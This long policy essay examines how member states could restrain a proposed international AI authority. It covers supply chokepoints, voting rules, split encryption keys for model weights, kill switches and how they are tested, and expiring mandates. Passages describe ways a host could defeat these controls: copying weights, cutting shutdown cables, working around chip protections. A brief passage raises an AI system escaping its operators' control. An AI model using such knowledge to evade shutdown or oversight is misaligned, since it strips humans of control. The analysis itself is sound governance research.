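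Even when AI writes most of the code, people still choose which problems to work on, check results and decide what to release. A small group with those responsibilities could become harder to replace as everyone else leaves. But a walkout that would have stopped the authority's research in 2024 might only slow it now. If AI learns to direct research as well, the authority could replace a departing scientist almost immediately.

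Physical work will take longer to disappear. Someone has to replace failed chips, fix leaking pipes, maintain generators and guard the doors. At a site with 500,000 chips, an annual failure rate of 9 percent, the rate in Meta's Llama 3 training, would mean 45,000 failures a year, or about 123 a day. If each took a technician two hours, which is a guess, the work would fill about 31 eight-hour shifts a day, or roughly 43 full-time jobs. Cables, cooling and power equipment would add a good deal of work. Even so, a few hundred people could probably keep such a site running, whereas building one takes thousands.

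A data-center technician is much easier to replace than a leading researcher, provided that the host state lets the replacement in. Until robots can do technicians' jobs, automating research therefore takes leverage away from the countries that train the best scientists but not from the host states, which already control the electricity and the roads.

Automation can also create a new dependence. If the authority replaced its researchers with AI rented from an American company, the US government could cut off the whole research workforce with a single order to the company. To avoid this, the authority would need its own copy of the model's weights and its own chips to run them on. Governments could then no longer disrupt its research by recalling staff, arresting them or denying them visas. But the authority would also have fewer human employees who might warn their governments or refuse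 an order if it began to misuse its power.

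## Would states carry out a threat to withhold supplies?

A threat can change the authority's decisions only if its board believes the state would carry it out. Since no authority exists, the nearest evidence comes from disputes in which one state controlled something that others badly needed. The Netherlands never used its monopoly in one such dispute, while China used its monopoly in another and the United States gave way.

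### What ASML was worth to the Netherlands

From 2022 to 2024 the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography machines to China. These machines are a generation older than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which export controls had kept out of China since 2019, but they can still print fairly advanced chips. Nikon is the only other company that makes them.

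In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan Rogers asks whether ASML gave the Dutch any leverage in these talks. Rogers, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments. He chose ASML because it is about the best chokepoint a smaller country could have. If it gave the Dutch no leverage, other countries probably can't expect much from weaker chokepoints.

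| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment |
| January 2023 | The two governments reach an unpublished deal to limit sales of DUV immersion machines to China |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licenses for the most advanced models |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licenses that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024 |
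| October 2023 | The United States claims jurisdiction over some less advanced models as well |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licenses for two of the advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands requires licenses for the less advanced models, so the American rule no longer applies to them |
| December 2024 | The United States uses its Foreign Direct Product Rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from other countries |

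The Dutch had good commercial reasons to refuse. Even in 2024, 70 percent of ASML's DUV immersion sales came from China. Rogers concludes that the Dutch wouldn't have imposed the controls when they did without American pressure. It is less clear whether they got anything in return.

At first sight, the United States and the Netherlands did withhold chipmaking equipment from China. The October 2022 controls hurt American equipment makers, and US officials presented this as a sacrifice to win Dutch support. The controls also addressed a longstanding Dutch complaint that Chinese firms were using American etching and deposition equipment to make up for their lack of EUV machines. The Dutch then took five months to impose their own controls, and ASML kept shipping after that. It reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November, and China's share of its sales rose from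 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. Even the American rule of October 2023 helped the Dutch government, which could tell China that it was acting under duress.

Rogers thinks most of this only looks like leverage. The United States wouldn't have restricted its own companies unless it expected to slow Chinese chipmaking. The US and Dutch governments had agreed the timetable in advance. When US officials learned how many machines ASML was shipping, they complained, and the Dutch soon revoked the company's licenses. Several of the former US officials wished they had pushed harder and sooner. They could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which one of them called a "pistol on the table", from the start.

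Former US officials' main reason for holding back was that the Biden administration wanted to work with its allies instead of coercing them. Some also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason.

ASML's own dependence on the United States explains much of this. Besides its light sources, some of its inspection tools come from California, and it makes EUV machines under a license from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch government had held back machines, the United States could have held back parts, then moved on to finance or military protection. Rogers infers that a middle power, meaning a country of some weight that isn't a superpower, has to meet three conditions to get real leverage from a chokepoint:

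1. It controls something that the leading power cannot easily replace.
2. Losing it would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same supply chain or elsewhere, for as long as the dispute requires.

The Netherlands met the first condition, perhaps the second, and not the third.

This small study covers one negotiation and was published as a preview of a longer paper. The former officials interviewed were reconstructing their reasons after the event, and few would want to admit that they had feared the Netherlands. More importantly, the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American companies or their suppliers. The interviews suggest that an unspoken threat had no effect on American decisions, but they don't show what an explicit one would have done.

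Later events suggest the result didn't depend on Biden's fondness for allies. In 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which could cut off companies like ASML from American components, software or customers if they didn't comply with restrictions on business with China. The Dutch trade minister objected that every country is responsible for its own laws. But Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* reports that the Dutch government sent a delegation to lobby against the bill and applied no pressure of its own. In July the government joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to make the AI supply chain less dependent on China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*.

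### China's restrictions on rare earths

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths. These metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. Within weeks, Fishman recounts, Ford had temporarily closed a factory for lack of magnets, and the weapons maker Raytheon was looking for another supplier of a mineral for its cruise missiles. The Trump administration agreed to reduce its tariffs in return for China easing the restrictions.

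That autumn the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, and China announced much broader ones on foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. The United States backed down again and began to relax its limits on sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay Farrell wrote with Newman, describes the June 2025 deal as the point when the United States began to learn what it is like to have its own methods used against it.

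The restrictions cost China very little, because it earned only about $3.4 billion from rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that the United States would lose more than $600 billion if its supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, fell by 30 percent. That seems high for one metal, but even a loss a hundred times smaller would exceed China's earnings from these exports. The United States could not find another source quickly, because a new rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to start producing. The US Treasury secretary was more hopeful, forecasting that the country could break China's hold in two years.

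It is hard to tell how much withholding rare earths achieved by itself. According to CFR's *Weaponizing Interdependence*, China was also keeping American goods out of its market, expecting farm states to complain to the White House. Fishman adds that the Trump administration has tended to back away from tariffs as soon as markets fall. Still, manufacturers were visibly running out of parts when the concessions came, so this is much better evidence of successful coercion than the ASML case.

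China has also kept the threat in place. It suspended the October controls for a year, then in November 2026 extended the suspension by only two months, to January 10, 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). A separate suspension of restrictions on exports of other critical minerals to the United States runs to January 27 (Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)). China never lifted the April licensing rules (Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)), so exporters still have to apply case by case.

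A chip-supplying state could do the same to the authority by licensing each shipment separately or renewing its permission every few months. The authority would then find it harder to build up a reserve, and its applications would reveal what it was buying.

China's long-term losses may exceed its lost exports. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths, and The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* predicts that China's leverage will weaken each time China uses it. But China has already won its concessions. A state that wanted to stop the authority from doing one particular thing might also accept long-term losses in return for that concession.

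### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes very simple chips, such as those that switch a car's lights on and off. It supplies about 40 percent of the chips of this kind that the European car industry needs, according to Bruegel's *The Nexperia crisis* (2025).

On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its restrictions on Wingtech to companies that Wingtech controlled, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economics minister took powers over Nexperia under an emergency law that no government had used since 1952. He said Nexperia's Chinese chief executive was improperly moving money and technology abroad. In a separate case, a Dutch court suspended the chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under independent management.

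On October 4 China banned exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Lawfare reports that Volvo and Volkswagen warned they might soon have to close factories. At the end of the month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce, under which the United States suspended its new rule for a year. China lifted the export ban on November 9, and ten days later the Dutch minister suspended his order. The Government of the Netherlands, in *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), called the suspension a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill, while Bruegel attributes it to "enormous pressure from China".

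China got only part of what it wanted. The minister could suspend his own order but not the court's, and a year later Wingtech still hadn't regained control. On November 11, 2026, the court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering with Nexperia. By then, according to court-appointed officials, Wingtech had in effect split off Nexperia's Chinese operations, and Nexperia was expanding in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)).

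The authority might be similarly divided. If its treaty gave some decisions to an independent tribunal or a safety panel, a member could frighten the board and still not get its way. The case also shows how much damage a shortage of a cheap part can do. An authority that had stockpiled processors could still run short of the simple chips in its power supplies and cooling pumps.

### Why China got more than the Netherlands

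| | ASML | Rare earths | Nexperia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the supply | The Netherlands | China | China |
| Did it stop deliveries to get its way? | No | Yes | Yes, for five weeks |
| What stopping would cost it | Much of ASML's business | A few billion dollars at most | Sales from one company's plant |
| Result | The Dutch adopted the controls that the United States wanted | The United States cut tariffs and suspended new export rules | The Dutch minister suspended his order, but the owner did not regain control |

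All three supplies were hard to replace at short notice, so difficulty of replacement can't explain the difference. China could afford to lose the sales, and it had other ways to hit back if the United States escalated. The Netherlands could have badly damaged American companies, but only by ruining its own most valuable company. The European Union behaved much as the Dutch had. Although ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf are based there, it accepted high American tariffs in 2025 in exchange for access to the US market.

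Each side's demands may also have mattered. China mostly wanted the United States to reverse measures it had only just taken, which is easier than abandoning an old policy. A member state would therefore probably have the best chance if it objected to a new decision, such as the authority's plan to give its AI control of some weapons, before the authority had built anything that depended on it.

Most of the suppliers in MacAskill's plan (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) look more like the Netherlands in 2022 than like China in 2025. However, they would be threatening the authority, not the United States. A young authority would have no army, no currency and no way to cut off ASML's parts, so Rogers's third condition might be easy to meet. It would become hard again if the United States took the authority's side. If the Dutch threatened to withhold machines from a body that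 the US government had paid for and relied on, they would face all the American countermeasures that discouraged them before.

The authority's best defense may therefore be the support of a powerful government. In 2018, the United States cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from American components, and within weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had ceased. It survived because Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump for a reprieve. The authority might be just as vulnerable to a cutoff, but several governments would own it and could intervene on its behalf.

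Governments can also back down when a dispute starts to hurt their own citizens. After Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the United States eased its sanctions on Russian oil and on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil to bring down prices, even though it was at war with Iran. Voters who used the authority's AI every day might be just as impatient with a government whose threat had led to them losing access to it.

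Companies also make it harder for states to carry out a threat to withhold supplies. The Dutch government was surprised to learn how many chipmaking machines ASML was selling to China. According to one American official, ASML's chief executive responded to US criticism by blaming the Dutch government. In *The Limits of Leverage*, guywj warns that using a chokepoint to apply pressure could discourage founders from starting companies in that country. A government that expects this would need a very good reason to restrict its leading exporter's sales.

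### One supplier or three

If three states each supply a different essential input, such as chip-printing machines, memory and processors, any one of them alone can stop the authority from getting new chips. But if all three make the same memory chips, and any one of them could expand production enough to meet the authority's needs, the authority would lose its supply only if all three refused.

Suppose, for illustration, that three states each have a 30 percent chance of carrying out a threat and decide independently. If each supplies a different input, any one of them can cut off a supply, and the chance that at least one does is 66 percent. If they all supply the same input, all three must act, and the chance of that is less than 3 percent. In reality, their decisions would not be independent. A scandal at the authority might provoke all three at once, which would narrow the gap between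 the two figures, but each might also keep supplying in the hope of profiting from the others' embargo.

In its campaign against Chinese chipmaking, the United States could stop sales of American equipment by itself, but DUV immersion machines were made by both the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Nikon. If only the Dutch had restricted them, Chinese customers could have bought from Nikon, so the January 2023 deal included the Japanese government too. Its terms were kept so quiet that CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* had to infer them from the companies' roles and Dutch law. Even after the Dutch agreed, ASML shipped dozens of machines before the controls took full effect.

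The authority would mostly have no substitute for a supplier of the most advanced chips. Suppliers of memory are partly replaceable, since the authority might outbid other customers for American memory if South Korea refused to sell. Sources of money and building sites are largely replaceable, at least until the authority has built something.

Under the first arrangement, one government willing to take the risk is enough to check the authority, but any one government can also coerce the authority for its own purposes. If South Korea threatened to stop supplying memory unless the authority published its new model, and the United States threatened to stop supplying processors if it did, the authority could not satisfy both. It would presumably give in to whichever state could harm it sooner or had more allies. Requiring several states to act together would prevent much of this abuse, but it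 would also make a justified threat less likely.

### What the authority could withhold

Members might come to need the authority as much as it needs them, especially under MacAskill's plan. They would agree not to train frontier models themselves, giving up the chance to develop a substitute for the service they were buying. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that reliance on AI controlled by American or Chinese companies would expose other countries' economies and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. Relying on an international authority would have the same drawback, though members would have some say in the decisions.

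The authority could threaten a member in three main ways. It could stop providing AI to the member's companies and public services. It could withdraw help with defense, including protection against cyberattacks by other AI systems. Or it could hold back the member's share of the income, if the treaty allowed this.

Losing AI services would hurt a member state almost at once. The authority can keep using chips it received last year, but a member can't stockpile next year's answers from a model that runs in someone else's data center. In the earlier example, a state's chip firms would lose $1 billion a month in sales by refusing to supply an authority with a two-year reserve. If the authority responded by withdrawing AI services worth $3 billion a month to that state, the state's losses before the authority began to run short would rise from $24 billion to $96 billion. These figures are invented,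 but withdrawing services would harm the member before a chip shortage harmed the authority, unless the member had a copy of the weights and enough compute to run them.

A host state is in a better position because it could cut the power to a data center as quickly as the authority could cut off its access to AI, within minutes. If the state supplied a large part of the authority's computing, both sides would start to suffer in the first week.

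The authority would have its own reasons not to cut off a country to protect itself. Its other customers would wonder whether they might be next, and some would start building alternatives. A cutoff might also harm people it wasn't aimed at, as the US order about Fable 5 did when Anthropic had to disable the model for everyone. The authority could easily close a government's own accounts, but it might struggle to exclude a whole country's businesses without harming neighboring countries.

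### Exchanging chips for access

A post in Forethought's newsletter suggests turning this mutual dependence into a deal, in a world where American companies develop superintelligence and no international authority exists. Britain, European countries, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the US military's.

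The deal needs to be backed by a threat that, if the United States refused access, these countries would sell their chips and equipment to China instead, in exchange for access to Chinese AI. The author concedes that the idea is far outside what politicians would now consider, but expects this to change as governments realize how powerful AI is becoming. Less drastic measures would also help. A country could host data centers for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, use so much AI that the companies couldn't afford to lose it as a customer, or buy large stakes in them. Much later, the author suggests, allies might also demand kill switches on American data centers, so that the United States couldn't abandon the deal once it no longer needed their chips.

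The ASML case is a serious objection to this plan. ASML's machines contain American light sources, so the Netherlands couldn't simply transfer its business to China if the United States objected. But a threat to withhold supplies is most believable when a country has little left to lose. The Dutch were arguing over sales of older machines, and giving way cost them only some revenue. A country that expected to lose its ability to defend itself might accept far more damage.

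An authority could make the same exchange with its members, who would supply it as long as it served them on equal terms. Their threat to withhold supplies would be weaker in one respect, because they would have no rival customer if the treaty had stopped all other frontier development, including China's. They could still carry it out, but they would get no frontier AI until the authority gave in or somebody built a new project.

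### The cost of waiting

The post warns that the middle powers' leverage will shrink as the United States pulls ahead, and advises them to start making demands early. Member states' leverage over the authority could shrink in the same way. Suppose that at first the authority would need 60 months to replace its chip supply and had a reserve that would last 24, so it would lose 36 months of output in an embargo. If each year without an embargo cut the replacement time by nine months and added three months to the reserve, the loss would fall to 24 months after one year, 12 after two and zero after three.

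States would tend to have the most leverage over the authority in its first years. But at that stage it would probably have done nothing to justify an embargo, and other members would see little reason to join one. By the time the authority's conduct alarmed them, it might be able to manage without their supplies.

The warning applies best to chip suppliers facing an authority with no rivals. An authority with competitors would keep needing new chips, and a host state's power over a site could even grow for a while.

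Withholding supplies gradually is risky at any stage. Fishman advises against tightening restrictions step by step because the target starts to adapt after the first one. Chinese chipmakers, for example, knew that controls on DUV machines were coming and bought as many as they could before the licenses ran out. An authority that saw a member drafting an export-control law could likewise place its orders early. A surprise cutoff would prevent this, but it would also leave no time to negotiate, and the other members might regard it as an attack on their investment.

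### Outsiders with little to withhold

Countries outside the authority would be freer to threaten it, since they would have no shares or votes to lose. But they would have little to withhold if, as in MacAskill's plan, most of the essential chip suppliers were members. A country that objected to the authority's plans but made no chips, machines or specialized materials would have to rely on diplomacy or force.

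Two important suppliers would remain outside the authority: Taiwan, which has chip fabs, and China, whose rare earths are used in many kinds of precision motors, including those in chipmaking machines. If both joined, or if members built their own fabs and refineries, the members would hold almost all the power to check the authority by withholding supplies.

The members could then try together to restrain the authority, or the country that dominated it. *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, which describes one form of the Intelsat for AGI plan, argues that the non-American members would have more bargaining power if they formed a coalition. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany control different steps in making the same chips, so the United States would have to retaliate against four allies at once and could not quickly replace any of them. It would probably try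 to split the group by offering one country better terms than the rest, much as it has won over allies with exemptions from its export rules.

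## Can a founding treaty make the dependence last?

Member states could use the founding treaty to try to keep their leverage from fading as the authority built up reserves and found other suppliers. The treaty could specify where the data centers go, give members the means to disable them, or make the authority's permission to operate expire unless members renew it. No state has tried any of this with AI, but in 1946 the United States proposed something similar for atomic energy.

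### The plan for atomic energy

Early that year a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, how the world could control the atomic bomb. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, concluded that inspectors alone could not police a promise not to build bombs. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would do all the dangerous work itself, mining the world's uranium and thorium, running every plant that could make bomb material, and carrying out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could run safer reactors under license, with fuel leased from the authority.

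The plants would still have to be in some country, and Lilienthal's group didn't expect the Atomic Development Authority to defend them against their host. A United Nations guard, they wrote, could be "little more than a token". Instead, the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations to maintain what they called a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, they expected events to go like this:

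1. Everyone would recognize the seizure as a sign of aggression, because no country could lawfully run such plants.
2. The country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The Atomic Development Authority would have kept stockpiles small and, where it could, "denatured" the material, mixing in something that made it unsuitable for bombs.
3. Other countries would use that time to take over the similar plants on their own territory, or to attack.

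*The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, recounts a scenario imagined by one member of the group. The ruler of a fictional country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to seize a plant. The other member countries go to war with him using conventional weapons, and the plant is their first target.

The plan relied heavily on the year's delay. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, thought the warning might be as short as three months. Wu adds that 25 years later nobody had shown that denaturing worked in practice. An AI authority would have even less time. A host that seized a data center would have working chips the same day, and it would also have the model if it could read the weights.

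Lilienthal's group mainly wanted to stop a host from capturing the plants. For an AI authority, it matters just as much whether hosts could restrain the authority itself. A strategic balance makes this harder for any one host, because having only a small share of the data centers limits how much it can shut down as well as how much it can seize.

The UN commission that debated the plan worried that the new agency might abuse its power. Wu writes that in a 1947 report the commission proposed that the agency own plants and materials only as a trustee for the states that signed. The treaty would set the principles for distributing the plants, because the commission thought these decisions affected world security too much to leave to the agency. An AI treaty could copy that rule, since a board free to choose its own sites could gradually move its work away from any host that gave it trouble.

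### Why nobody tested it

The United States would have kept its advantage while the plan took effect. The Atomic Development Authority would first take control of raw materials, and the Americans would hand over plants and secrets later, on a schedule written into the charter. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have such plants on its own soil. Vannevar Bush, a member of Acheson's committee, had insisted on stages. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home and was relying on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had a large army.

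Baruch presented the proposal in June 1946 and added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet government also objected to international ownership of the plants as interference in its internal affairs, refused to let inspectors stay in the country permanently, and wouldn't give up the veto.

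That December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. The two sides never settled their differences. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, and the talks stopped in November.

There is therefore no evidence about whether a strategic balance would have held. The negotiations do illustrate why any schedule for giving up power is hard to agree on. Whoever moves last keeps its leverage longest, so each side wants the other to go first. Wu also faults American planners for designing a system that would work technically while paying little attention to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. Anyone drafting safeguards against American control of an AI authority would likewise need to consider whether the United States could accept them.

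### Votes and keys

MacAskill's plan adds two technical safeguards to its even split of data centers between the United States and the other founders. Leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches that can disable a data center. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the means of decrypting them, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could read them.

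These safeguards sit beside a voting system that favors the United States. Votes follow equity, which Forethought's version of the plan divides like this:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% |
| On sale to other members, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could block any of these, because everyone else together has only 48 percent of the votes. To pass one, it would need five other founders to agree and nearly 15 percentage points of the vote beyond its own.

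However, companies' shares carry no votes, which could remove part of the restraint. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes, and the American 52 percent would make up 67.5 percent of those votes, just over two-thirds. Only the rule about six founders would then stop the United States from making major decisions alone, and the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves that rule out. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so under the draft the United States could then rewrite the whole agreement alone. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill says he is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. But the draft also leaves out the kill switches and the encryption, and a safeguard that one member can vote away won't last long in a serious dispute.

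The keys divide power differently from the votes. With nine founders, six must agree to decrypt the weights, so any four can block decryption.

| | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the other eight do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary decision | Yes | No |
| Make a major decision | No, if the founders' rule applies | No |
| Decrypt the weights | No | Yes, if six of them agree |

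MacAskill's main fear is that the United States would take full control of the data centers once the project had created AGI. If the United States did this, the other founders could decrypt a copy of the AGI and run it on their half of the computing power. That would break the voting rules, but the encryption wouldn't prevent it. Lilienthal's group had something similar in mind when it wanted every major power to have plants on its own territory.

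### How to split a secret

In a footnote, *My favourite version of an international AGI project* suggests dividing the weights by Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. Weights can take up terabytes, so the project would probably encrypt them with a short key and split the key instead.

Suppose the key is 7 and two people must cooperate to recover it. The line *y* = 7 + 3*x* crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person gets the point (1, 10) and the other gets (2, 13). Lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so neither person can work out the key alone, but together they can draw the line and read off the 7. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one point gives no clue at all.) A system that requires six people uses a curve whose equation goes up to *x*⁵, because it takes six points to determine such a curve.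 Each of the nine founders gets one point.

The mathematics is sound, but it protects weights only when they are not in use. Training a model requires readable weights, so the host of the training site could copy them before anyone had encrypted them. Chips also need readable weights to answer users' questions. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip package, which makes copying harder. But a host state would have the machines, and plenty of time and experts to try to get around that protection.

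Founders also can't take back their consent once a model is running. If six of them agree in January to run a model and two change their minds in February, the data centers already have the key. The founders would have less control over the model in daily use, which is probably the one they would worry about, than over models in storage. The project could reduce this problem by having the machines erase the key every 30 days, so that the founders would have to supply it again. Members would have to be confident that the machines had erased the key and that nobody had kept a copy of the weights.

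Intelsat shared all its technical information with members. A comment on the online version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* suggests that an AI project could instead distribute encrypted chunks of the weights. That would make it harder for one careless or disloyal member to leak a model. But if the chunks were the only copies, four founders could make the model unusable by withholding theirs, and might demand something in return for returning them.

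### Who should be able to press the switch?

Emergency shutdown systems are common in industry. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where these systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A refinery's owner installs the system to protect its own plant, whereas under MacAskill's plan, governments that distrust one another would each have access to a switch on equipment they had paid for together.

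Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that American lawmakers want kill switches without having made clear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. MacAskill settles who would have access, but doesn't say whether one leader could act alone. It makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each founder has a 1 percent chance every year of trying to shut down the data centers wrongly, because of a mistake, a hacker or an attempt at extortion, and that these events are independent:

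| Founders who must act in the same year | Chance of a wrongful shutdown within ten years | Founders who would have to refuse to prevent a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 9 |
| 2 | 3% | 8 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 6 | Almost none | 4 |

The 1 percent figure is invented, and the real chance of a joint error would be higher because the same false alarm or hacker could affect several governments at once. Still, requiring two or three founders to act together looks much safer than letting one act alone, and the United States would need many allies to block a justified shutdown.

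A founder that could use the switch alone would also be strongly tempted to use it for extortion. The eight smaller founders would each own, on average, less than 2 percent of the project. If one of them destroyed every data center, it would lose a small investment, while the United States would lose more than 25 times as much. The members with the least at stake would therefore have the most bargaining power, unless they feared retaliation or badly needed the authority's services.

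MacAskill accepts that the United States plausibly wouldn't agree to such switches. He mentions a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a specific fraction of the chips and can destroy only those. This would largely remove the danger of extortion, but could also remove most of the leverage. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their investments, the United States would have 78 percent of them and the other eight about 3 percent each. Germany could then threaten to destroy only 3 percent of the computing power, less than ordinary breakdowns might destroy in a year. Giving every founder an equal ninth would make the threat more serious, but the United States would be paying for chips that others could destroy.

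The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, has a different design. Its *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if their deal broke down, the two countries would destroy only the computing power built since the deal began, for example with kill switches that each side controlled on the other's chips. This would return both roughly to where they had started. An AI authority could adopt this principle if members kept older data centers of their own. If the authority owned all the frontier computing power from the beginning, there would be no earlier balance to return to.

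A switch that only suspends work would be easier to use than one that destroys chips. Members could turn a data center off for a week while they investigated a complaint, then turn it back on. But a host that had seized the site could use that week to look for a way around the switch, so the treaty might need both kinds of switch, with a higher threshold for destroying chips.

### Checking that the switch works

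Members would have to test the switch themselves, because the operator of a data center could easily lie about whether it was connected. They can't test a destructive switch on a whole site, but they could test a sample. Suppose inspectors trigger the switch on 300 chips picked at random. If 1 percent of all the chips had disconnected switches, the chance that all 300 would respond is about 5 percent. A perfect result would therefore be good evidence that at least 99 percent of the chips were connected. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, the test would cost perhaps $10 million, a trivial amount for a site worth more than $30 billion. The test wouldn't detect chips that the operator has hidden from the inspectors, or anything the operator does after they leave.

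The shutdown signal also has to reach the site through cables the host controls, so a host that wanted to keep a data center running could cut them. The designers could instead make the chips stop unless they regularly receive a new code from the members. Cutting the cables would then shut the site down within days. This design would be harder to obstruct, but a technical fault or a few stubborn governments could shut everything down.

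Governments would need domestic laws that let them do what the treaty allowed. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that if an AI system escaped its operators' control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut its electricity. In two recent incidents, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Colgan and colleagues also found that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. This is also true of MacAskill's plan. If an American company ran the data centers, a court might have to decide whether it should obey a foreign prime minister's order to destroy its customers' chips, unless Congress had already passed a law requiring it to.

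### Making data centers easy to attack

If a switch might fail, members could keep the option of destroying a data center from outside. The Forethought newsletter post that proposes exchanging chips for access mentions putting American data centers where they are easy to attack, such as in space. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have a similar idea. They expect rival powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, they recommend building data centers in rural areas so that an attack wouldn't kill civilians.

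Vulnerable data centers give leverage only to countries with the weapons to attack them. The United States, Russia, China and India have all destroyed satellites in tests, but none of the other eight founders in MacAskill's plan has. Putting the data centers in orbit would therefore expose them mainly to the strongest member and to countries outside the project. Most of the founders could hardly bomb a site in Indiana either, and an attack on American soil could start a war. Making the data centers easy to attack might make sense between the United States and China, but it would give the Netherlands very little leverage.

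The attackers would also have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers argues that counts of chips and data centers alone probably don't accurately predict how close a project is to a dangerous capability. A member state would know more than a rival superpower, since it could have citizens on the staff and a seat on the board. But it would have to weigh their reports against the risk of destroying its own investment over a false alarm.

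### Permission that expires

States could avoid relying on violence or sabotage by giving the authority a mandate that expires after a fixed time unless enough of them agree to renew it. They then wouldn't need an agreement to stop it.

The UN Security Council used an expiring mandate in 2014, when it let convoys carry aid to civilians through four border crossings into Syria without the Syrian government's consent. The Council had to renew this permission periodically. Russia, Syria's ally, used the threat of a veto to reduce the four crossings to one by 2020, and in July 2023 it vetoed another renewal, so the permission lapsed. Russia wouldn't have had this leverage over a permanent mandate. A treaty that let any one member refuse to renew the authority's mandate would carry the same danger.

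The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a veto in the same way. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025. Russia and China opposed the sanctions but couldn't stop them from returning in September.

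An AI treaty could similarly require six of the nine founders to renew the mandate each year, so that any four could end it. Weighting votes by investment would be a mistake if the aim is to restrain the United States, which would hold 52 percent. It could then end the mandate alone, and the other founders could not end it without American support.

Members would have to replace MacAskill's draft treaty no later than five years after AGI is developed, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. He took the idea of a temporary treaty from Intelsat, whose temporary agreements gave other members a chance to reduce COMSAT's power. But Intelsat kept working under those agreements until the permanent ones took effect, so missing a deadline didn't shut it down. Five years after AGI would also be very late, because by MacAskill and Hadshar's own argument, a project might by then be able to dominate the world.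 MacAskill has since become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven only by better software would be relatively muted. If he is right about that, a deadline a few years after AGI might still come in time.

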